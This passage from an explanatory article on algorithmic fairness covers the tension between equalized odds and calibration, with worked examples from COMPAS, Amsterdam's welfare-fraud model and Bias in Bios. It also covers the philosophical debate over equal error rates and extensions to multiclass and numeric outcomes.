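They tested four ordinary learning algorithms and 16 combinations of those algorithms with five fairness techniques, including the reduction. They trained each of these 20 methods with 50 random settings, producing 1,000 models per scenario. They ran 11 scenarios on six data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people, five from the US Census Bureau and one from a medical survey. In each scenario, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and post-processed it to a range of gaps. Post-processing matched or beat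 every training method at every gap, within the margin of error. The reduction took about ten times as long to train as the boosted decision trees it was built on.

On three of the five census tasks, the winning score came from a model trained with a fairness technique. Those techniques were therefore of some use in producing accurate scores, though not in producing fair decisions. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain this. Their finding is strong evidence for developers who are allowed to set thresholds by race. It is less useful to a lender who isn't, because the winning method requires such thresholds, whereas a classifier trained by the reduction can leave race out of its inputs.

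### Models trained before anyone knows the task

Tabular foundation models create a new difficulty because their users have no training run in which to impose a constraint. A developer trains such a model once, on a huge variety of tables. A bank, for example, then gives it a table of past customers with known outcomes, and the model predicts the outcomes of new customers without further training.

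Kenfack and colleagues therefore build fairness into the original training. For each synthetic table, their program randomly picks a column to serve as the protected attribute. One part of the model predicts the outcome and another predicts the protected attribute, both from a shared representation. A "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the second part's training signal before it reaches the shared representation, so the representation loses information about the group. The bank later marks a column such as sex as protected in its table of past customers, but doesn't have to supply that column for new customers.

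The 32–75% improvement in average fairness came with a 2–11% loss of accuracy, compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model. On income data from Alabama, the fairness-trained model was competitive with the reduction method when the protected attribute was sex, but the reduction method did better on equalized odds when the attribute was age. One reason may be that the part of the model that predicts the group is not given the outcome. Zhang and colleagues use this design for demographic parity, so the training does not specifically target equal error rates. The main comparisons also leave out post-processing, the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

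### Reweighting in Amsterdam

A simpler technique adjusts the training data once and then trains as usual. The standard version, by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives each person the weight P(Y) × P(G) / P(Y, G), which makes the weighted base rates equal. With ProPublica's counts, a Black reoffender would get a weight of 0.91 and a white reoffender 1.18. Among people who did not reoffend, a Black person would get 1.10 and a white person 0.88.

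Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, note that reweighting often works well on benchmarks but guarantees nothing, because it ignores everything else recorded about people. They considered a single feature that follows a bell curve for each group and outcome, and worked out when the most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity automatically, whatever the relative importance of the two kinds of error. Equal base rates, the only condition that reweighting addresses, are not enough, because the feature must also separate the two outcomes equally well in both groups, with the same ratio of spreads.

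The city of Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include sex or nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
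|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalize the figures in the second row, which is neither equalized odds nor equal opportunity. The difference matters because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, about 40% compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. Even if the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in that row to 13.7%, the non-Dutch FPR would have been 34%, still 8 points above the Dutch rate.

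Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not merited investigation. On test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the existing FPR gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one attribute could leave the model unfair to people with a combination of attributes, such as migrant women.

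In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, reversing both of the original model's gaps. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

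Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The training data differed from the real applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would be 18.3%, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to about 7 percentage points. A pilot of this size could not reliably show whether the reweighting had worked.

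In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can establish discrimination only after it has occurred, and that preventing it means addressing its causes instead of adding "some optimization on top". Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023. The model's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city has gone back to using caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis.

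## Conflict with calibration, and the dispute over equal error rates

Equalizing error rates usually makes some other comparison between the groups worse, whether the developer changes the thresholds or the training. Simple arithmetic shows that no version of COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. Philosophers and statisticians have since argued about whether to give up equal error rates or equal predictive values, and several doubt that fairness requires equal error rates at all.

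### The identity behind the COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova derived the conflict from the four cells of the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people with a positive outcome, and the classifier marks TPR × pN of them positive. It also wrongly marks FPR × (1 − p)N of the others. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Therefore

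FPR × (1 − p)N = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

This holds for any classifier that correctly marks at least some people as positive. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are equal, and the FPRs differ by the same ratio as the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p). In Broward County those odds are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 65% in both groups, which is close to the average for COMPAS, the FPR has to be 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 21.

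A county can choose which of the three rates to leave unequal. The first two rows below hold white defendants at their actual rates and work out what the identity then requires for Black defendants. The last row gives the rates after the equalized-odds repair:

| Equal in both groups | Left unequal | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (59.1%) and FPR (23.5%) | TPR | 32.0% | 52.3% |
| PPV (59.1%) and TPR (52.3%) | FPR | 38.3% | 23.5% |
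| FPR (38.3%) and TPR (61.6%) | PPV | 63.0% | 51.1% |

Under the first option, COMPAS would identify only 32% of Black reoffenders, down from 72%. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be the best choice in some cases, since the first two shrink the disparity among people with one outcome but may increase it among people with the other.

The identity allows two exceptions: equal base rates, and a classifier with no false positives. Such a classifier has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in every group, even if it misses half the reoffenders in each. If people marked negative must also turn out negative equally often in both groups, the second exception requires perfect prediction.

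### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that no one has yet turned into decisions. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
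- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. Equalized odds for a score is stricter than the balance conditions because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average, so it conflicts with calibration too.

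The proof compares two ways of adding up a group's scores. In a calibrated score, 100 people with a score of 0.3 include 30 with a positive outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The same is true at every score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positive outcomes, pN. Now let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average for people with a positive one. The total is also (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives

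(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. If the base rates differ, both equations can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. With Broward County's base rates, if reoffenders in both groups had an average score of 60%, people who did not reoffend would have an average score of 42% if they were Black and 26% if they were white.

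When base rates are equal, a score can always meet the three conditions by giving everyone the base rate, but such a score does not distinguish between people. A more informative score may or may not meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results hold whether a program or a judge assigns the scores.

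In practice, developers usually get calibration rather than equal error rates, without deliberately choosing it. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that training a model only for low prediction error often makes it calibrated within groups. Such a model will usually violate equalized odds when base rates differ.

### What can be kept together

The theorem concerns average scores and does not rule out equal error rates for decisions based on a calibrated score, which are sometimes possible. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a set of decisions can come from a single cut-off c on some calibrated score exactly when, in every group, at least a share c of the people marked positive have the positive outcome and more than a share 1 − c of those marked negative have the negative one.

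The repaired COMPAS ratings pass this test at a cut-off of 50%. After the repair, 63% of Black defendants rated higher-risk reoffend, as do 40% of those rated low-risk. For white defendants the figures are 51% and 29%. If the county used these four percentages as scores, they would be calibrated by construction, and a cut-off of 50% for everyone would reproduce the repaired ratings with their equal error rates. The scores would still violate the balance conditions, since the average score among reoffenders would be 54% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants. They would also be less informative than the original scores, because the repair relabels some people at random.

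Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated scores can satisfy only a single equal-error constraint, and that meeting it is no better than randomizing a share of an existing classifier's predictions. Suppose group A has a base rate of 50%, and its members with a positive outcome have an average score of 70%. In group B, the base rate is 40% and the average is 60%. A developer can lower group A's average from 70% to 60% by withholding the scores of a random half of the group and giving these people the base rate of 50% instead. Group A's scores remain calibrated, but half its members lose their individual predictions and nobody in group B gains anything. The average score of group A's members with a negative outcome also rises from 30% to 40%, while group B's stays at 27%, so the gap between these averages grows from 3 points to 13.

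Demographic parity is no easier to combine with the other criteria. The average of a calibrated score is the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. Equalized odds, as McNamara's formula implies, allows demographic parity only if base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third would repay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers:

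| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice: TPR, FPR, share selected | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds: TPR, FPR, share selected | 70%, 30%, 43% | 70%, 30%, 34% |
| Equal selection: TPR, FPR, share selected | 70%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 26%, 30% |

Only the random choice meets every criterion, and it does not depend on who will repay. In the last row, the bank selects equal shares of both groups, but among those who will not repay, young workers are two and a half times as likely to be selected as experienced workers.

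These results show that a choice is necessary, but not which choice to make. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposes modified versions of equalized odds and predictive parity that are compatible with each other. Most of the philosophical debate has instead been about whether equal error rates in their usual form deserve any weight.

### Error rates and the distribution of risk

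Corbett-Davies and Goel object that an error rate depends on everyone's risk, while discrimination is a matter of how a decision maker treats people at the threshold. Suppose a court considers preventing a crime twice as valuable as avoiding one person's detention. If a defendant's risk is r, detention is worth its cost when r × 2 is at least 1, so the court should detain people with a risk of at least 50%. It applies this threshold to two groups of 200 defendants whose risks it knows exactly:

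| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 20%, released | 100 | 150 |
| Risk of 60%, detained | 100 | 50 |
| Would not reoffend | 120 | 140 |
| Of these, detained (FPR) | 40 (33%) | 20 (14%) |
| Would reoffend | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, released (false negative rate) | 20 (25%) | 30 (50%) |

People with the same risk get the same decision, and the score is calibrated, but the FPR is more than twice as high in group A, only because more of its members have a risk of 60%. To lower group A's FPR to 14%, the court would have to release 57 of these members, about 34 of whom would reoffend, while detaining everyone in group B with the same risk.

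Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the rates include many people far from the margin where the decision changes. It also means that an FPR can improve when a group's situation gets worse. If the police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences and bring in 100 more defendants with a risk of 20%, the court will release them all. The FPR then drops from 33% to 20%, though the court treats nobody better than before.

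In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of such an arrest and supposed that the best threshold for detention was 25%. The best thresholds that equalize the FPRs would then be 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts its conclusion that the threshold for white defendants would be too strict.) White defendants with a risk of 20% would be jailed unnecessarily, while Black defendants with a risk of 30% would go free. Much of the resulting harm would fall on Black communities, since most victims of violence know their attacker. In a 2023 revision with three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are worse than some available alternative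 on every goal at stake.

They also dispute the claim by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates reward a decision maker for collecting better data on the group with more errors. Their risk estimates were about equally informative for both races. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. When they made the estimates for Black defendants less informative, the FPR for this group fell. It matched the white rate once the estimates ranked such pairs correctly only 57% of the time, where 50% is pure chance. By then, which Black defendants were detained depended largely on chance rather than risk. Requiring only equal FPRs can therefore reward a decision maker for using worse data. Full equalized odds makes this harder, because less informative estimates also lower the TPR.

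The objection is sound if the scores are close to people's true risks and a mistake does the same harm in each group, but neither condition is safe to assume. For example, suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment and has two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. The lender looks at full credit histories in one group and approves the better half, so 45 of the 60 people who would repay get loans. In the other group, it looks only at the neighbourhood, gives everyone a score of 60% and approves nobody. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same, but the TPR is 75% in the first group and zero in the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves condemn this kind of redlining, which the gap in TPRs reveals but a test of calibration would miss.

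Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that thresholds might differ if, for example, detention did more damage to Black defendants and their communities. But that argument depends on how much harm each mistake does and would apply even if the error rates were equal.

### Whether anyone has a complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that an unequal FPR need not wrong anybody. His main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. Whenever the teacher gives a B, the chance that it is correct is 80%:

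| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| All papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| Rate of false Bs (FPR) | 10% | 40% |

A student in Section 2 called Filbert gets a B for a paper that deserved an A. He complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B in his section as in the other. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because a B there has the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that an inequality is unfair only if someone has a complaint about it, and that someone has a complaint only if the inequality gives them a reason to prefer being in the other group. Suppose the teacher now grades Section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, of which three, or 25%, are wrong. Only 15% of the students there who deserved an A get a B, compared with 40% in Section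 2, but Long thinks Filbert should now be glad to be in Section 2.

Filbert can still complain that his own grade is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this a non-comparative complaint, whereas a comparative complaint is about being treated worse than someone else. Long denies only that Filbert has a comparative complaint.

His argument is weaker than it looks, because the numbers have two possible explanations. The A papers in Section 2 may be closer to the borderline, so that a careful reader mistakes them for B papers more often. In that case, Filbert's paper would have got the same grade in either section, and Long is right. Or the teacher may have noticed that Section 2 is weak and read its papers with lower expectations. In that case, the same paper would have had a better chance in Section 1, and Filbert has good reason to wish he had been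 there. The 20% is the chance of error for someone who knows only that a paper got a B, so it doesn't show how the teacher would have treated Filbert's paper in the other section.

Long also tries to explain why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them must stay home. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of exclusion, so the rate is the same for men and women. Here fairness requires equal rates among qualified people. But if the organizers have to guess people's heights from their stride length, they don't know who is qualified and can't run such a lottery. They can equalize the rates only by excluding some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

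In another of Long's cases, a variation on COMPAS, a county gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest instead of jailing them. Equal FPRs would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Long concludes that the criterion has an appealing result in the original COMPAS case only because the group with the higher base rate is also the disadvantaged one.

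Whatever its cause, an FPR gap can harm people who do not reoffend. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average added time differs between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend by that amount times the FPR gap. If the rating adds ten months and the gap is 21 percentage points, the difference is about two months. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Long concedes that false positives may do more harm when they are concentrated in one community, and that this could justify a higher threshold there.

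### People, coins and rooms

An even simpler example comes from Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, uses it as the score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. No other algorithm could be expected to predict better, and this one ignores the rooms. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. But suppose the coins fall like this:

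| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the label | 12 people at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 people at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Landed heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| TPR | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| FPR | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The base rates are equal, so no impossibility theorem applies, but the algorithm still violates equalized odds. It also violates predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe relied on. Room A's coins are easier to predict because their labels are further from 50%. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that ten of them are not necessary for fairness. The exception is calibration within groups, which his argument does not rule out.

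*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins and require different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas a risk score of 60% means that 60% of other people with similar records reoffended. A defendant may object to being judged by what others did.

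Hedden anticipated part of this reply. He replaces the coins with real people and any calibrated algorithm, and again divides the people at random between two rooms. The algorithm may still violate equalized odds, but no one is treated unfairly because of their room. This shows that equal error rates are not strictly necessary for fairness. The example is a poor guide to large social groups, though, because random division gives two large rooms nearly the same mix of people. With as many defendants as in Broward County, chance would rarely produce an FPR gap of more than about 3 points. A gap of 21 points has some systematic cause, which may or may not be unjust.

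Even where the cause is unjust, the algorithm may be the wrong thing to change. Hedden compares the algorithm to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers. A city can keep the charge, which reduces traffic, and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a county could keep an accurate score but change the decisions based on it, or address the conditions that lead to arrests.

### What to believe and what to do

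The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a role for error rates by separating belief from action. She writes that equal predictive accuracy "relates primarily to questions of belief and not to questions of action" (quoted in Loi and Heitz, 2022, *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*). Calibration helps a judge estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge must also decide how much risk of jailing someone needlessly is acceptable to prevent a crime, and fairness requires that this balance not depend on the defendant's group.

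Hellman looks for evidence of that balance in the ratio of the FPR to the false negative rate. For COMPAS it is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.8% to 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% to 47.7%). The mistakes lean towards detention for Black defendants and towards release for white defendants, as they would if the county cared less about jailing Black people needlessly. But she treats unequal ratios as a possible sign of unfairness, not proof, and the court with two groups illustrates why. Its ratios are 1.3 and 0.3, even though it weighs the two mistakes the same for everyone. Her position is therefore compatible with Hedden's.

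Whether calibration or equal error rates matter more may depend on what people use the prediction for. Loi and Heitz imagine a website that predicts how likely its users are to enjoy a film. Its scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so men waste more evenings on films they dislike. Equal error rates would not necessarily fix this. The films men wrongly chose might have had a 10% chance of pleasing them, compared with 40% for women, so the same number of mistakes would leave men worse off.

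Their other example is a judge who uses a rating of high or low risk to decide on parole. Prisoners who would not reoffend suffer one unit of harm if the judge keeps them in prison, and nobody else suffers any. If the error rates are equal, the average harm among these prisoners is the same for men and women, even if a high rating means a different risk for each sex. Loi and Heitz conclude that breaking calibration is unfair to the website's users but not to the prisoners.

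The second verdict depends on averaging only over people who would not reoffend, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. After the COMPAS repair, 38.3% of such people in each group are wrongly rated higher-risk. They make up 18.6% of all Black defendants and 23.2% of all white defendants, because a larger share of white defendants would not have reoffended. A white defendant who doesn't know whether he will reoffend would have some reason to object.

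Loi, Herlitz and Heidari clarify this disagreement by proposing that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit and harm, whatever their race or sex. If the fact that a person will reoffend justifies detention, everyone who won't reoffend should face the same chance of jail, which requires equal FPRs. If the justification is the risk that a court can reasonably attribute to the person, people with equal risks should face the same chance, which a single threshold provides. The first answer is more natural for loans, where an applicant who would repay seems to deserve credit. It is harder to defend for detention, because a court has to decide before the person has either reoffended or refrained from reoffending.

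### Are the base rates themselves just?

The impossibility results and the risk-distribution objection both rely on the recorded base rates. Chouldechova warns against taking these rates as given, because they count arrests, and most crimes never lead to an arrest. In the FBI statistics she cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. The recorded rates in Broward County, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, could therefore reflect equal rates of reoffending if the police caught Black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones. Calibration and equal error rates would then no longer conflict for actual offences, but COMPAS, which is calibrated to arrests, would be overstating the risk of Black defendants. Long thinks some miscalibration of this kind is likely and that courts should correct it by adjusting the scores, not by equalizing FPRs.

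Differences in policing are a less convincing explanation for violent offences, which researchers consider less prone to this kind of bias. For policing alone to explain rates of 21% and 12%, the police would have to catch Black offenders 1.75 times as often. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore think part of the difference is real.

A real difference in reoffending between groups can still be unjust. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that such differences result from social and economic discrimination, but deny that this makes estimates of present risk inaccurate or that changing the scores would lead to better policy. This answers the charge of inaccuracy, but it doesn't fully answer a defendant who would not have reoffended and who goes to jail because poverty or past policing made his record resemble those of people who did. Equal error rates would reduce the number of people in his position,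 but they would do so whether or not injustice had caused the difference.

### A reason to investigate

Hardt and colleagues claimed less for their criteria than many who later used or attacked them. They wrote that neither satisfying nor violating equalized odds proves whether a classifier is fair. They offered the criteria as a way to find possible problems to study more closely in each case. Hedden accepts that a violation may be some evidence of bias, and Long accepts that it is a reason to examine how the decisions are made.

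Such an examination can reveal faults that error rates would not. COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated to new arrests across races, which shifts attention to policing and to the county's choice of threshold. But the scores clearly overstate women's risk relative to men's. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5. Comparing FPRs could easily miss this, because the inflated scores raise the FPR for women while women's lower base rate reduces it, and the two effects might cancel out.

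## More than two outcomes: classes, numbers, rankings and text

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Hospitals sort patients into several levels of urgency, insurers set prices, and recruiters rank candidates. Equalized odds requires the decision to be independent of the group given the outcome. Hardt and colleagues note that this definition applies to outcomes of any kind, including numbers and structured objects, but they defined equal opportunity only for yes-or-no predictions. Equal TPRs and FPRs also only make sense with one positive and one negative outcome. Anyone who applies the criteria beyond yes-or-no decisions therefore has to choose which rates to compare, and most choices leave some unequal treatment undetected.

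### Counting the conditions

With K classes, a confusion matrix has a row for each actual class and a column for each predicted one. Full equalized odds requires every rate in the matrix, such as the share of nurses whom the classifier labels as teachers, to be the same in all groups. The K rates in a row add up to 100%, so if K − 1 of them are equal, the last one is too. There are K rows, and with M groups there are M − 1 comparisons with the first group, so

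number of equations = K(K − 1)(M − 1).

With two classes and two groups, equalized odds requires two equations, one for the TPR and one for the FPR. With ten classes and four groups, it requires 10 × 9 × 3 = 270. The auditor also needs enough people in each of the 40 combinations of group and actual class, because each row of a group's confusion matrix uses data from only one combination.

The methods for enforcing the criterion also extend to more than two classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reduction method, which penalizes each violation during training. The extended method compares each group with the average for every pair of actual and predicted class, which takes 400 inequalities for ten classes and two groups. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extends the linear program that repairs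 a trained classifier. In its tests on synthetic data with three classes and three groups, 30% of the repairs that minimized total mistakes made the classifier stop predicting at least one class. Giving rare combinations of group and class as much weight as common ones reduced this to 0.2%, but also lowered overall accuracy somewhat.

### What equal recall leaves open

A common compromise is to require only that each class have equal recall across groups. The recall of a class is its TPR, the share of its actual members whom the classifier assigns to it. For ten classes and four groups, this takes 30 equations instead of 270. Putzel and Lee call this criterion multiclass equality of opportunity. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) argue that equal opportunity does not carry over to several classes, and call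 the criterion "diagonal equality". Equal opportunity compares people with one particular outcome, whereas equal recall uses one rate from every row of the matrix.

One of Putzel and Lee's examples is a tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend within one, two or three years, or never. Suppose it makes these predictions for people who never reoffend:

| | Never | Three years | Two years | One year |
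|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Group B | 70% | 2% | 8% | 20% |

Recall is 70% in both groups, but members of group B are ten times as likely to be placed in the most alarming category. Putzel and Lee therefore consider the full criterion important for such a tool. They think equal recall may be enough when a college sorts admitted students into an honours programme, a scholarship or an ordinary place, since all three are good outcomes. Even there, students who deserved a scholarship but missed out might mostly enter the honours programme in one group and get ordinary places in the other.

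Besides equal recall, their intermediate version requires that the share of misclassified people assigned to each class be the same in every group. A group can still do worse on one kind of mistake if it does better on another. The shares also depend on base rates, so two groups with identical confusion matrices can fail the test.

Averaging over classes can hide a large gap in one class. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of facial expression recognition, takes the largest difference between groups for each class and then averages over classes. If one of ten expressions has a gap of 30 points and the others have none, the average is 3 points.

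### One class against the rest

Auditors can also turn each class into a yes-or-no question and use the ordinary binary measures. This can produce false alarms. Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers will pay on time, pay late or default, with the same rates in both groups:

| | Predicted on time | Predicted late | Predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on time | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Paid late | 20% | 40% | 40% |
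| Defaulted | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The classifier satisfies full equalized odds. In both groups 60% pay on time, but in group A 30% pay late and 10% default, while in group B 10% pay late and 30% default. If an auditor tests "late" against the other two classes combined, the FPR is 14% in group A and 20% in group B. The gap arises only because group B has more defaulters, whom the bank often mistakes for late payers.

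This classifier also satisfies demographic parity, since it predicts on-time payment for 56% of each group and each of the other outcomes for 22%. With two classes, no informative classifier can meet both criteria when base rates differ. Grazioso and colleagues prove that an informative classifier can meet both with three or more classes, but only if the differences in base rates cancel out in its predictions. They expect such cancellation to be extremely rare in practice. It happens here because the bank can't tell late payers from defaulters.

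One-against-the-rest tests more often miss a gap than show a false one. The same researchers divided people in US census data into three classes by income and education, and trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the class. The largest difference between men and women in any cell of the confusion matrix was 33 percentage points. When they merged the model's predictions into "low income and low education" and "everyone else", the gap was 9 points, and when they trained a new model on that binary question, it was 7.

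Testing each class against the rest can still understate the largest gap between groups. On data about university students, grouped by gender and by whether they came from abroad, the largest gap was 61 points. In the three one-against-the-rest tests of the same model, the gaps were 43, 45 and 40 points. Chance probably accounts for part of each figure, because the researchers took the largest of several gaps and calculated each gap on only a tenth of the data at a time.

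### The most accurate fair classifier

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, worked out what the most accurate classifier looks like under equalized odds, equal recall or demographic parity. For equalized odds, it gives each class i the score

score of i = P(Y=i | x) − Σ c(i, j, g) × P(Y=j, G=g | x),

where x is the person's file and the sum covers every actual class j and group g. The number c(i, j, g) is a price for predicting i when someone in group g actually belongs to class j. It tends to be positive if this happens too often in that group compared with everyone else, and negative if it happens too rarely. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score and may settle ties at random. With all prices at zero, it simply picks the most probable class.

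The formula requires only the probability that a person belongs to each group, so it can help when race isn't recorded. But a lender who estimates race from the rest of an applicant's file could still face legal objections to using proxies.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of celebrities, combining labels such as "young" and "male" into groups and labels such as "smile" and "big nose" into classes. They allowed each group's rates to differ from the overall rates by at most 5 points. The version that adjusts an already trained model gave these results:

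| Groups and classes | Equations for exact equality | Accuracy before and after | Largest gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 12 | 75.8%, 75.2% | 15 points, 6 points |
| 4 groups, 8 classes | 168 | 63.5%, 60.9% | 44 points, 8 points |
| 8 groups, 16 classes | 1,680 | 56.3%, 46.4% | 71 points, 26 points |

In the largest test, the repair lowered accuracy by ten points and still left a gap five times the limit. The formula is optimal only if its probabilities are correct, and in practice a model has to estimate them. It's therefore unclear how much of the ten-point loss was necessary for fairness and how much came from estimation error.

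### Surgeons and paralegals

An older study, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), measured gender gaps in recall across 28 occupations. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

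A simple model based only on which words occurred recognized 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model recognized, so a recruiter relying on it would see a field even more male than it was. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the model did at recognizing them relative to men (correlation 0.85).

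Deleting first names, pronouns and titles narrowed the gaps with little effect on accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.74. The remaining words carried information about gender, since a second model guessed gender correctly from the edited text 65.5% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

The team also swapped the gendered words in each biography, which changed 5.5% of the predictions. Among people whose occupation the classifier got right only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys. Both errors count as misses in recall, although a paralegal mistaken for an attorney might get a better job offer.

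### When the outcome is a number

Suppose an insurer predicts people's medical costs for the coming year. Equalized odds requires that among people whose costs turn out to be exactly $4,317, the predictions have the same distribution in every group. But *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) notes that the same value may not occur twice, so there may be only one such person in the data.

The simplest response is to sort costs into ranges, or bins. But narrow bins contain too few people, and wide ones mix people with different outcomes. Among people with costs between $4,000 and $8,000, the average might be $5,000 in one group and $7,000 in the other. A perfect predictor would then give the second group higher predictions and fail the test.

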